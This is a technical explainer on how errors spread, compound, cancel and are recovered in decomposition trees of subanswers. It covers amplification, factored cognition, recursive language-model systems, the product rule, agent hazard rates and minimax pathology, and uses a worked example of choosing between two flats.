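# How errors spread, compound and cancel in trees of subanswers

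## What a decomposition tree is and where it can go wrong

A decomposition tree is a way to answer a large question by splitting it into subquestions, splitting those again where they are still too hard, and combining the answers level by level into one. Committees have long worked this way. AI safety researchers took an interest in the later 2010s because they needed a way to oversee AI systems on questions too large for any one person to judge. Developers now build language-model systems this way to get through long documents and long calculations. The final answer depends on many smaller ones that its reader never sees, and some of those may be wrong.

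### One question over two levels

A couple has to choose between two flats, A and B. The question is too broad to answer at a glance, so they divide it:

- Which flat costs less each month?
  - What is the rent?
  - What do heating and electricity cost?
  - What does travel to work cost?
- Which flat is better to live in?
  - How large and light are the rooms?
  - How noisy is the street?
  - How far away are the shops?
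- Which flat carries less risk?
  - How long does the lease run?
  - Are there signs of damp?
  - How quickly does the landlord repair things?

Each question, together with the work of answering it, is a *node*. The original question, "Which flat should we rent?", is the *root*. The nine questions at the bottom are *leaves*, which the couple answers directly by reading a bill or standing in the street on a Saturday night. A *split* turns a question into subquestions, a *merge* combines their answers, and a *subanswer* is the answer that goes from a node to the node above it. *Depth* is the number of levels below the root, and *breadth* is the number of subquestions per split. This tree has depth 2, breadth 3 and 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 nodes.

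On the cost branch the merge is plain addition:

| Monthly cost | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 1,200 | 1,100 |
| Heating and electricity | 140 | 120 |
| Travel to work | 60 | 150 |
| Total | 1,400 | 1,370 |

The subanswer passed up the tree is "Flat B, by 30 a month", without the bills and train fares used to work it out. Arithmetic can't settle the root question, because someone has to weigh 30 a month against a noisier street. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) work through a larger example of the same kind, comparing two designs for a public transit system. They split the comparison into usefulness, cost and possible problems, and keep splitting until they reach questions about details such as average waiting times and the interest rate on city debt. They point out that combining the answers takes value judgments,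 for example about which risks are acceptable.

Building a decomposition tree also requires deciding when to stop splitting problems. *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model makes that decision. For each problem, the model either lists subproblems or declares it a unit problem, which it then solves directly. A problem therefore becomes a leaf because a person or model judged it small enough, and that judgment can be wrong too.

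### Where the idea comes from

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wanted trustworthy judgments on questions too hard for any available judge. His proposal, which he called amplification, gives assistants to a weak but trusted reasoner, typically a person with little time. In the 2018 version, a person receives a question, thinks of a helpful subquestion, gets an answer from a copy of a model, repeats this several times and then writes the final answer. The researchers train the model to predict what the person and copies would answer together, and the improved model serves as the assistant in the next round. If all goes well, the model eventually approximates a vast team of copies of the person, although nobody runs the full tree.

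The scheme depends on the assumption that a person who coordinates several copies of the model does better than a single copy, as Christiano and colleagues state openly. Their experiments test this only lightly. They used five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and a hand-written program split the questions in place of a person. The model learned these puzzles nearly as fast as one trained on the correct answers. This result supports the training method, but the researchers acknowledge that it leaves open whether people can split messy questions well.

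Ought, a non-profit research organisation, took up the open part in 2018 under the name factored cognition. *Factored Cognition* describes a person who has 15 minutes to answer a question and can hand up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. Each copy can in turn have 100 assistants, so there can be 10,000 of them two levels down, and no one thinks for more than 15 minutes. Ought hoped that people or models who each see only a small piece could together answer questions that none of them could answer alone. It was never obvious that all thinking can be divided this way. A problem halfway through a mathematics textbook depends on concepts that the reader has built up over weeks, and a newcomer with 15 minutes doesn't have them.

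Much of decomposition's appeal for oversight was that it produces small steps, which a person can inspect. By 2022 the workers in Ought's trees were language models. In a tutorial on programming such trees, Ought contrasted systems in which people supervise each reasoning step with systems in which they supervise only the final result, and presented factored cognition as the way to supervise steps.

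More recent systems use the same structure for a more practical reason than oversight, which is that a language model can attend to only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) gives a model two operations: "call" opens a fresh context for a subtask, and "return" sends back the answer and discards the reasoning behind it. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) lets a model write code that cuts a long input into pieces and runs further model calls on them, with up to three levels of nesting. Both systems build decomposition trees, so each call that splits up its task depends on the answers its subtasks return.

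### Why errors decide whether it works

An overseer who trusts the root answer trusts every node beneath it. The partner who reads "Flat B, by 30 a month" relies on three leaves and an addition without checking any of them. Small steps help because each one is easy to check, but they also remove the context in which a mistake would stand out. Someone who adds three numbers without knowing where the flats are cannot tell that a train fare is absurd.

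The problem gets worse as the tree grows, because a right answer higher up usually depends on several right answers below it. Christiano and colleagues saw accuracy fall slightly with each added level for this reason. To put numbers on such effects, we will use a tree of breadth 3 and depth 4, which is larger than the example of choosing a flat but still easy to count.

| Level | Nodes | Work at each node |
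|---|---|---|
| 0 (root) | 1 | one split, one merge |
| 1 | 3 | one split, one merge |
| 2 | 9 | one split, one merge |
| 3 | 27 | one split, one merge |
| 4 (leaves) | 81 | a direct answer |
| Total | 121 | 40 splits, 40 merges, 81 direct answers |

A regular tree with breadth *b* and depth *d* has (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1)/(*b* − 1) nodes. With *b* = 3 and *d* = 4, that is (243 − 1)/2 = 121, and about two thirds of them are leaves. Whoever merges the answers at the root reads three subanswers, each condensing the work of 40 nodes, and never sees the 117 nodes below level 1. Adding another level would bring the tree to 364 nodes, but that person would still see only three subanswers. Real trees are less regular, but a regular one keeps the arithmetic simple.

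### Where an error can enter

An error enters at a node when the node's own work is wrong even though everything it received was right. The chance of this is the *per-node error rate*. It differs from *root accuracy*, which is the share of original questions that the whole tree answers correctly.

A split can introduce an error before any subquestion is answered. Suppose flat B has a service charge of 80 a month and the couple forgets to ask about it. Every figure in their cost table is correct, and so is the addition, but they reach the wrong conclusion because flat A is actually cheaper by 50. A split can also distort a question, such as by asking for last month's heating bill in August, or omit information needed to answer it. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues describe how a subproblem can be an instruction to reverse a list, with no list included. Their system shows each node only its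 own question, not the questions above it, so the node can't recover what the split leaves out. People make a similar mistake when they judge arguments. In an experiment on claims about film reviews, Ought (2020) found that judges accepted a claim whose supporting points left out what it asserted.

The most familiar error is a wrong leaf, as when someone misreads a tariff or looks up the wrong train. A merge can fail even when the subanswers are correct, because someone adds them up wrong or, at the root, gives 30 a month too much weight.

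Errors can also arise in the messages that carry answers up the tree. Suppose the person who looks up travel costs writes "14 for A, 35 for B", meaning per week, and the person doing the addition reads the figures as monthly. The leaf answer and the arithmetic are both correct, but flat B now looks 99 a month cheaper instead of 30, which may be enough to outweigh a noisy street. Messages are easy to overlook as a source of error because they belong to no single node. The 121-node tree has 120 messages going up, besides its 40 splits, 40 merges and 81 direct answers.

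The root answer alone doesn't show which of these cases occurred. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, avoided this problem by using a task where every intermediate decision has a known right answer. The task was to work out the value-added tax on cross-border sales, which takes five linked decisions: classify the goods, find the country whose rules apply, look up the rate, check for exemptions, and decide whether the buyer must account for the tax instead of the seller. Santos varied only the number of language-model agents that shared the work. With few agents, the earliest mistake tended to be in the choice of country, while with five narrow agents it tended to be in the last decision, which depends on all the others. This pilot used 40 invented cases, too few to settle how finely to divide such work, but it suggests that a finer division can move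 errors towards the merge instead of removing them.

### What can happen to an error afterwards

Suppose flat B is the right choice, and the cost table is as before but without the service charge. If the person who looks up train fares gives B's travel cost as 190 instead of 150, B's total becomes 1,410, flat A now looks cheaper by 10, and the wrong subanswer is passed up the tree. If the other two branches favour different flats, cost decides, so the error *spreads* to the final answer and the couple rents the wrong flat.

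If the figure had been 170, B's total would have been 1,390, still below 1,400. The merge *absorbs* this error because the verdict "Flat B" is still right, and if only the verdict is passed up the tree, the error affects nothing above. An error can also be absorbed later. Even if the verdict on cost is wrong, the root answer stays right when comfort and risk both clearly favor flat B.

Now suppose the travel figure is 190 after all, and someone else has put B's heating and electricity at 80 instead of 120. The two errors *offset* each other, so the subanswer is correct, at 1,370, even though both leaves are wrong.

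Absorption and offsetting help on any single question, but they make root accuracy a poor guide to the accuracy of the nodes below. Yang and colleagues trained small models to decide whether the player to move can force a win on a four-by-four Go board, and to write out the search behind the verdict. A model that wrote its whole search as one running text gave the right verdict on 96.9% of new positions, but its search was a valid proof with the right verdict on only 81.6%. On about 15% of positions, it reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. For the model that used call and return, the figures were 99.2% and 96.9%. A faulty search can easily end on the right verdict because there are only two possible verdicts and the board is small, and the researchers suspect shortcuts. The figures do not separate absorbed errors from offsetting ones or from guesses. On a question with thousands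 of possible answers, the gap between correct answers and valid reasoning would probably be much narrower.

The effect of an error also depends on how it looks to the parent node. Santos deliberately broke parts of the tax system. When an agent timed out or a shared tool went down, every arrangement of agents coped. When Santos planted a single false record in the correct format, accuracy fell in every arrangement, and it fell most where the work was most finely divided. The agents probably handled the outages better because a missing answer is easier to notice than a plausible wrong one.

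### Trees and chains

A chain is a tree of breadth 1, in which every question has a single subquestion and every answer feeds a single further step. Much of what researchers know about errors in language models comes from chains. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), for example, language models work through a very long task one tiny step at a time, with error correction along the way.

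A chain of 121 nodes has a depth of 120, so a mistake at the bottom passes through 120 further steps, none of which combines it with other subanswers. In the example tree, a mistake at a leaf passes through only four merges, but each merge combines it with two other subanswers that may outweigh or offset it. Results from chains therefore give fairly direct evidence of how errors build up along one path, but little evidence of what happens when a merge combines one wrong subanswer with several right ones.

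Yang and colleagues add that errors can also accumulate in one long chain of reasoning, so splitting the work into separate contexts did not create the problem. They see a modest advantage for the tree, because a subtask's scratch work disappears when it returns, and a mistake corrected before then never reaches the neighbouring branches. If the subtask returns a wrong answer, however, the error still passes up the tree.

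In many real trees, some subquestions form chains, where each depends on the answer to the one before. One task that Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues used is to replace each word in a list with its length and then reverse the list. The reversal can't be done until the lengths are known, so the two subquestions are linked and the tree becomes a network. Errors can then spread between neighbouring subquestions as well as up the tree. If a length is wrong, the final list will be wrong even if the reversal is done correctly.

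## When small error rates multiply

The simplest way to estimate a tree's accuracy is to assume that nothing absorbs, offsets or repairs a mistake, so one wrong node makes the root answer wrong. If the tree has *n* nodes and each is independently right with probability *p*, the root answer is right with probability *p*^*n*. At 99% accuracy per node, the root answer is right about 90% of the time with ten nodes, but only about 37% of the time with a hundred.

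When the per-node error rate *e* is small, *p*^*n*, where *p* = 1 − *e*, is close to exp(−*ne*). Here *ne* is the expected number of errors in the whole tree. A tree with one expected error has about a 37% chance of containing none, and raising that chance to 90% requires reducing the expected number to about 0.1.

### What the rule demands of the example tree

The formula behind the 121 nodes adds up the levels of the tree, *N* = 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*. Multiplying by *b* raises each power by one, so subtracting *N* cancels all but two terms and leaves *bN* − *N* = *b*^(*d*+1) − 1. Dividing by *b* − 1 gives *N* = (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1)/(*b* − 1).

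If each of the 121 nodes is one chance of error and each is right 99% of the time, the root answer is right with probability 0.99^121, or about 30%. A target root accuracy *s* requires a per-node accuracy of *p* = *s*^(1/*N*), where *N* is the number of nodes. For 90% accuracy at the root, each node must be right about 99.91% of the time, which allows one error in roughly 1,150 answers. For 99% at the root, each node can make only one error in about 12,000 answers.

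Adding a level puts a new root on top of three copies of the old tree, which roughly triples the number of nodes. Root accuracy becomes the cube of its old value, multiplied by *p* for the new root, so an accuracy of 30% drops to less than 3%.

| Depth | Nodes | Root accuracy at 99% per node | Root accuracy at 99.9% per node | Per-node accuracy needed for 90% at the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 96.1% | 99.6% | 97.40% |
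| 2 | 13 | 87.8% | 98.7% | 99.19% |
| 3 | 40 | 66.9% | 96.1% | 99.74% |
| 4 | 121 | 29.6% | 88.6% | 99.91% |
| 5 | 364 | 2.6% | 69.5% | 99.97% |

Counting one chance of error per node understates the risk. If every split and every merge carried its own 1% risk, the 121-node tree would have 161 chances to go wrong and a root accuracy of 20%.

### How far a given accuracy reaches

The same equation also gives the longest task that a system can finish at a chosen success rate *s*. Solving *p*^*H* = *s* for *H* gives the horizon formula, *H* = ln(*s*)/ln(*p*). For a target success rate of 50%, a system that gets 99% of its steps right has a horizon of 69 steps. If it gets 99.5% right, the horizon is 138 steps, and at 99.75% it is 277.

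Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw an optimistic conclusion from this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The accuracy gains in that sequence shrink from half a percentage point to a quarter, but each one doubles the length of task the system can complete. On a benchmark of short questions, such a system would seem to have stopped improving. The paper uses the formula only for intuition, and its experiments show step accuracy falling as a task goes on.

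Pessimists use the same arithmetic. Razied, a forum commenter quoted in *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, objects that even halving the error rate, which would be an outstanding feat, only doubles the length of a coherent output. The disagreement is about how hard it is to halve an error rate, which can't be worked out from the formula.

In a tree, the horizon is measured in nodes, and each added level uses them up quickly. If each node has three children, 99% accuracy per node and a 50% target allow 69 nodes, enough for a tree of depth 3, which has 40, but not for one of depth 4. Cutting the error rate tenfold raises the limit to 693 nodes, enough for depth 5, which has 364, but not for depth 6, which has 1,093. The tree can therefore be two levels deeper, with about nine times as many nodes.

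### The four premises

The rule rests on four premises: every step is needed, errors are independent, the error rate is constant, and nothing repairs an error.

The essay *Toward a reliability theory of AI compound systems* distinguishes splits into parts that must all succeed from splits into alternatives, where one success is enough. Take three subanswers that are each right 90% of the time. If the merge needs all three, it has the right inputs 73% of the time. If it needs only one, the figure is 99.9%, provided that the merge can tell which one is right. Widening a tree lowers its accuracy in the first case and can raise it in the second. Most of the splits in this report are of the first kind. For example, you can't total the cost of a flat without the rent. Even in splits of this kind, some wrong subanswers don't change the answer above them, and the effective exponent is then smaller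 than *n*.

If errors are not independent, the usual result is that the rule is too pessimistic. Suppose a system handles half of all root questions perfectly, while on the other half each of its nodes errs 2% of the time. The average per-node error rate is still 1%, but the 121-node tree now gets 54% of the root questions right instead of 30%, because the errors bunch together on fewer questions. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, expect correlation to make long tasks fail faster, on the grounds that a confused agent tends to stay confused. But when every step is needed, the first error has already lost the task, and further confusion costs nothing more. For their expectation to hold, the chance of a first error would have to rise with length, which is a failure of the constant-rate premise instead. (Correlation does real damage when a system asks several copies the same question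 and takes a vote.)

The root is most likely to fail when no two errors ever fall on the same root question. Its chance of failure is then *Ne*, the highest it can be under any pattern of dependence. This limit is called the union bound. By this bound, requiring 99.917% reliability per node guarantees 90% at the root of the example tree, whether or not errors are independent. If they are independent, 99.913% is enough. At high reliability, then, independence hardly affects how good the nodes need to be.

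Root accuracy depends almost entirely on the sum of the nodes' error rates, so variation from node to node matters little in itself. If the 81 leaves err 0.5% of the time and the 40 nodes above them 2%, root accuracy is still 30%. But if nodes err more often in larger trees, accuracy falls faster than *p*^*n*, and an estimate based on small trees will be too high.

A process that can repair its errors need not become steadily less reliable as it gets longer. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes comparing the product rule with a model in which a process is either on track or off it and can return. Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of taking the process off track if it is on, and a 10% chance of bringing it back if it is off. Over a long run, losses and returns balance, and the chance of ending on track settles near 0.10/(0.10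 + 0.01) = 91%. Under the product rule, that chance falls toward zero.

### LeCun's argument about generated text

The best-known use of the product rule in AI is an argument about language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with each token depending on those before it. Yann LeCun, a machine-learning researcher then at New York University and Meta, argued that this method is doomed. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024) supposes that each token has a probability *e* of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. LeCun calls this problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

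In an interview, LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that slides for a later seminar state the assumption next to the formula. The argument depends on independence less than this suggests. The chance that a whole text is free of errors always equals the product of the chances that each token is right given that all earlier ones were. If the error rate under that condition never drops below some fixed positive *e*, the decline is at least exponential, whether or not errors are independent.

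The argument depends much more on the assumption that a model can't recover from an error. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun* pointed out that a model reasoning in writing can give a wrong answer and then correct it. The probability of error then rises and falls within a single text, which the formula doesn't allow. LeCun's defenders in the same discussion reply that a model trained to imitate human writing gets few examples of its own mistakes being corrected, so its output drifts further from its training data. That is a reasonable worry about training, but it only makes recovery less likely, while the formula assumes recovery is impossible.

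The numbers also count against LeCun's argument. Miranda calculates that the chance of a fully correct text halves about every 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% per token, and about every 700 at 0.1%. Language models write sound answers far longer than that, so either their rate of fatal errors per token is much lower or the token is the wrong unit to count.

### If only a few decisions matter

The second possibility is the one that Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, defend. They cite work in which only about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. These key tokens carry factual claims, logical turns and references back to earlier material. Grammar and the immediate surroundings settle most of the rest. They therefore use two error rates:

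P(correct) ≈ (1 − *e*_key)^*k* × (1 − *e*_non)^(*n*−*k*)

Here *k* is the number of key tokens. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens, 90 of them key. If the error rate is 1% on the key tokens and almost zero on the others, the whole text has a 40% chance of being correct. If the error rate were 1% on every token, that chance would be about 1 in 23,000.

That is a large difference, but if key tokens are a fixed share of the text, accuracy still declines exponentially, only with a smaller exponent. The stronger claim in *Beyond Exponential Decay* is that *k* grows more slowly than *n*. If *k* grows like the logarithm of *n*, accuracy declines as a power of the length. If it grows like the square root, the decline is steeper but still slower than exponential. If *k* stops growing at some maximum, accuracy levels off, because further text adds no key tokens. The 9% figure can't show how *k* grows,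 since it is a proportion and not a growth rate. The minor errors also have to become rare fast enough for their expected total to stay finite, and a rate that merely tends towards zero isn't sufficient. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that they assembled their model from other people's results, and that nobody has measured its quantities together on one benchmark.

In a decomposition tree, the objection is strongest within a node. A node may write thousands of tokens to settle one question, so its error rate should depend on the few decisions in that text. The objection is weaker between nodes, because whoever split the question presumably asked only for subanswers that seemed necessary. If only two of every three subanswers mattered, the example tree would have 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 critical nodes, and root accuracy at 99% per node would be 73%. But each level would still have twice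 as many critical nodes as the one above it, so the same problem would appear at a greater depth.

### Do agents have a half-life?

Agents, language models that work through a task by taking many actions, allow a more direct test of the product rule. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, and recorded how often agents completed each. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a model with one parameter fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. This constant failure rate, which survival analysts call a constant hazard, gives each agent a half-life, like that of a radioactive isotope.

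If an agent's chance of failing in the next minute stays constant throughout a task, doubling the task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing Monday's and Tuesday's. The longest task an agent can do with 80% success should then be 0.32 times as long as the longest it can do with 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data at the time, METR estimated these lengths at 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, and Ord considered the difference from 0.32 to be within the noise. Ord took the model's fit to the data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

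If the hazard is constant, an hour-long task has the same chance of success whether it is done as one piece or as six ten-minute pieces. Splitting the work would therefore gain nothing by itself, and the added splits and merges would bring their own risks of error. Decomposition is worth doing only if it lowers the error rate on each piece or makes the pieces easier to check.

Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new fit of the METR data. The fit used the Weibull distribution, S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)^κ), whose hazard is constant when κ = 1 and falls over time when κ is below 1. The estimates of κ were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For a given half-life, agents would then do better on very long tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts, and worse on short ones. The difference is large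 at high reliability. The longest task with 99% success is 1/69 of the half-life under a constant hazard, and about 1/1,160 with κ = 0.6. METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and puts the 99% horizon about twenty times higher, so Ord regards that horizon as very uncertain.

This retraction may have been premature. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% chance of failure at each step and the other half have a 10% chance, with both rates constant. Then 63% of attempts survive the first ten steps, 75% of those survive the next ten, and 83% of the remainder survive the ten after that. The hazard seems to fall only because most attempts at the hard tasks fail early. Ord had warned of this in a footnote in 2025. Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that a success curve of the kind fitted to METR's data, with κ below 1, is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays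 constant or rises within each task, which undermines the later conclusion.

Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these cases. If tasks differ greatly in difficulty, two attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together, and the amount of agreement shows how much of the apparent decline comes from the mix of difficulties. Zhao applied this method to METR's two public data releases and found no sign of a falling hazard. In the older release, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard for all five of the strongest agents. The newer release gave weaker support for a rising hazard, and none when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps would be as a separate task. METR's data cannot test this assumption.

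Direct counts of steps also leave it unclear whether the error rate stays constant during a run. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, ran nine mostly older models on artificial tasks of varying length. Of only three curve shapes tested, the constant-rate curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. Yet the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Mittal interprets this as a rising hazard, but the agents rarely recovered from a first error, so late steps would be wrong more often even if new errors arrived at a steady rate. Mittal's projections also show why the product rule works poorly with an average. The mean accuracy per step was 0.61, which would give a 2% success rate over eight steps, but the projected rate is 42%, probably because it averages over models and tasks that differ widely.

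How much reliability falls as tasks get longer depends on the kind of work. Khanal and colleagues gave ten models 396 tasks that would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours, and scored the share of each task completed. The score for software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while the score for document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), Chen, Wang and Qu's survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

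Zhao's own experiments come closest to isolating the effect of length. A model received a starting number and two lists of coefficients, and had to work through a chain of multiplications and additions. Each chain of 24 steps was also the first half of a chain of 48, so the same steps appeared in a short task and a long one. In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long ones. A second model, tested on chains of 48 and 96 steps, did 31 percentage points worse on the shared half in the long task. Longer lists in the prompt accounted for most of the loss in the first model and about half in the second. A smaller loss appeared even when no step used the result of another, so wrong earlier results cannot be the whole cause.

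Although this result comes from two small models on one kind of arithmetic, it suggests that the error rate per step isn't constant. This matters for trees because a step that is reliable in a short task may be less reliable in a long one. The result also gives decomposition some support, because when Zhao gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a fresh task, starting from the correct intermediate number, its error rate fell back to that of the short task. A node in a real tree gets a short, fresh question too, but the number it starts from may be wrong.

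## When a wrong subanswer changes the answer above it

Under the product rule, one wrong node always makes the root answer wrong, but a merge can still produce a right answer from a wrong subanswer, as happened with the smaller error in the couple's travel costs. The *sensitivity* of an answer to one of its subanswers is the chance that the answer goes from right to wrong when that subanswer goes from right to wrong and nothing else changes. It depends largely on how the parent combines its children.

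### The same mistakes under different merges

Suppose each of three subanswers is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, and the merge never fails. If the parent needs all three to be right, as when someone adds up rent, heating and travel, the parent is wrong with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%. If the parent follows the majority, as when the couple takes whichever flat wins on two of cost, comfort and risk, it is wrong only when at least two subanswers are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

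If the parent needs all three subanswers to be right, one that goes wrong makes the parent wrong whenever the other two are right, so the sensitivity is 0.9² = 81%. In the other 19% of cases, the parent was already wrong. Under the majority rule, the same mistake changes the parent's answer only if exactly one of the other two is wrong, so the sensitivity is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%.

The 2.8% figure assumes that the correct verdicts on all three branches favour the same flat. If flat B is better on cost and comfort but flat A carries less risk, a mistake about either cost or comfort tips the majority, unless a mistake about risk offsets it. The couple then picks the wrong flat 17.2% of the time, about six times as often, with the same merge and the same error rate. This particular problem doesn't arise for copies of a single question, which a system might also put to a vote, because they all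 share one right answer.

The effect of a wrong subanswer can also depend on whether it is a false alarm or a miss. Suppose three inspections of flat B each have an independent 10% chance of being wrong, and the flat is judged faulty if any of them finds a fault. If the flat is sound, a single false alarm makes the answer wrong, which happens 27.1% of the time. If all three inspections should find a fault, the answer is wrong only when all three miss, which happens 0.1% of the time.

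### From one level to the next

In a tree, the output of one merge is an input to the next. If a share *q* of subanswers is wrong at one level, the share at the level above is 1 − (1 − *q*)³ where parents need all three, and 3*q*² − 2*q*³ where they follow a majority of three that should agree. Repeating the calculation from leaves that are wrong 10% of the time gives these error rates:

| Levels above the leaves | All three needed | Majority | Majority, merges also fail 1% of the time |
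|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 27.1% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 2 | 61.3% | 0.23% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.002% | 1.06% |
| 4 | 99.98% | below 0.0001% | 1.03% |

Majority merges remove nearly all the error that comes from the leaves, but not the error that the merges themselves introduce. In the last column, the root's error rate settles just above the 1% that its own merge contributes. If merges fail by themselves more than one time in nine, the error rate instead climbs towards 100% as the tree gets deeper. Taking a majority also increases the error rate when most subanswers are already wrong. For example, if 60% are wrong at one level, 64.8% are wrong at the next.

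For small error rates, one approximation covers all these merges. If a node's own work fails with probability *e*, and the node has *b* subanswers with sensitivity *s* each, then

*q*(next level) ≈ *e* + *bs* × *q*

If *bs*, the breadth times the sensitivity, is below 1, the error settles near *e*/(1 − *bs*), where *e* is the error each level adds. If *bs* is 1, the error grows by *e* at each level, and if *bs* is above 1, the error grows geometrically until it is too large for the approximation to hold. With breadth 3, *bs* equals 1 when the sensitivity is one third. At *e* = 1%, a sensitivity of 0.2 keeps the error at about 2.5% however deep the tree is, while a sensitivity of 1 roughly triples the error at each level.

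Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Design and Analysis of LLM-Based Algorithms*, prove a related bound for the size of errors, and it also covers networks in which several nodes use the same subanswer. They assume that the error in a node's output is at most the node's own error plus *S* times the sum of the errors in its inputs. The error at the root is then at most

Σ (over nodes *w*) Σ (over paths from *w* to the root) *S*^(path length) × *E*_*w*

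where *E*_*w* is the error that node *w* adds. The proof applies the assumption at the root, then at each of the root's inputs, and so on down. Every step down multiplies the contribution by *S* and makes the path one link longer.

If every node of the 121-node tree adds the same error, the bound on the root's error is 121 times that error when *S* = 1, about 13 times when *S* = 0.5, and 5 times when *S* = 1/3, because each of the five levels then contributes equally. Each node in a tree has only one path to the root, but in a network where two nodes reuse one subanswer, its error can reach the root by two paths and be counted twice. The bound describes the worst case, in which all errors shift the root's answer in the same direction, so numerical estimates whose errors partly cancel will have a smaller error at the root.

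### Recovery and its ceiling

A later step can also produce a right answer after receiving a wrong one, and this *recovery* doesn't have to be deliberate. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared each step of language models' written working with the correct working. When the models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from their training examples, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. The researchers suspect memorisation, since the models had probably seen many finished products during their original training but few of the steps in between.

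They also proved a limit on what recovery can achieve in a chain that repeats one operation. Suppose each step turns a right value into a wrong one with probability *e*, and a wrong value into the right one with probability at most *c*. If *s*_*n* is the chance of being right after *n* steps, then

*s*_*n* ≤ (1 − *e*) × *s*_(*n*−1) + *c* × (1 − *s*_(*n*−1))

The first term counts chains that were right and stayed right, and the second counts chains that were wrong and recovered. Errors and recoveries balance when accuracy is *c*/(*c* + *e*), as in Miranda's on-track model, and long-run accuracy can't exceed that value. For *e* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.08, this ceiling is 0.08/0.10 = 80%. At each step, the bound falls by a tenth of its remaining distance to the ceiling, so accuracy can be at most 98% after one step, 87% after ten and 82% after twenty. Without recovery, accuracy would be 67% after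 twenty steps.

The ceiling depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so either halving *e* or doubling *c* raises it from 80% to 89%. A ceiling of 99% requires recovery to be 99 times as likely as error, which is possible only if *e* is no more than about 1%.

The proof assumes that *e* is the same at every step, whatever came before, that *c* remains an upper limit however long the chain has been wrong, and that *e* + *c* is less than 1. Zhao's arithmetic experiments cast doubt on a constant *e*, because the same steps went wrong more often inside longer tasks. The proof also assumes that each step has a single right value, which is easier to relax. Dziri and colleagues restate the result for valid and invalid states, so that several lines of reasoning can count as correct.

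The ceiling depends on *c*. Dziri and colleagues expect *c* to be far smaller than *e*, because in a task like multiplication a wrong input rarely leads to the right output by luck. The ceiling is then close to zero, and they conclude that language models may be inherently limited on long tasks of this kind. This conclusion assumes that recovery happens only by luck. If a model corrects its own working, *c* could be many times *e*, which would make the ceiling high.

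Branching makes recovery less effective. Suppose each parent in the 121-node tree needs all three subanswers but has a chance *c* = 8% of reaching the right answer when any of them is wrong. With *e* = 2%, root accuracy is 22%, compared with 9% without recovery. As the tree gets deeper, accuracy falls to about 8%, whereas a chain with the same two rates could stay at 80%. Recovery lowers the sensitivity *s* to a lone wrong subanswer from 1 to 1 − *c*, so with three subanswers the growth factor *bs* is about 3(1 − *c*). Errors therefore stay small only if nodes recover from more than about two thirds of the wrong subanswers they receive.

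### Game trees, where looking deeper can hurt

Around 1980, researchers working on game-playing programs ran into growing errors of this kind. A program that can't search to the end of a game looks a few moves ahead, scores the resulting positions with a rough rule, and works backwards. It assumes that it will choose the move with the highest score on its own turns and that its opponent will choose the move with the lowest. This procedure, called minimax, merges noisy subanswers at each step. *Pathology on Game Trees* (Nau, 1980) described an infinite class of game trees for which a deeper search makes the choice of move more and more random, contrary to programmers' general belief that searching deeper gives better moves.

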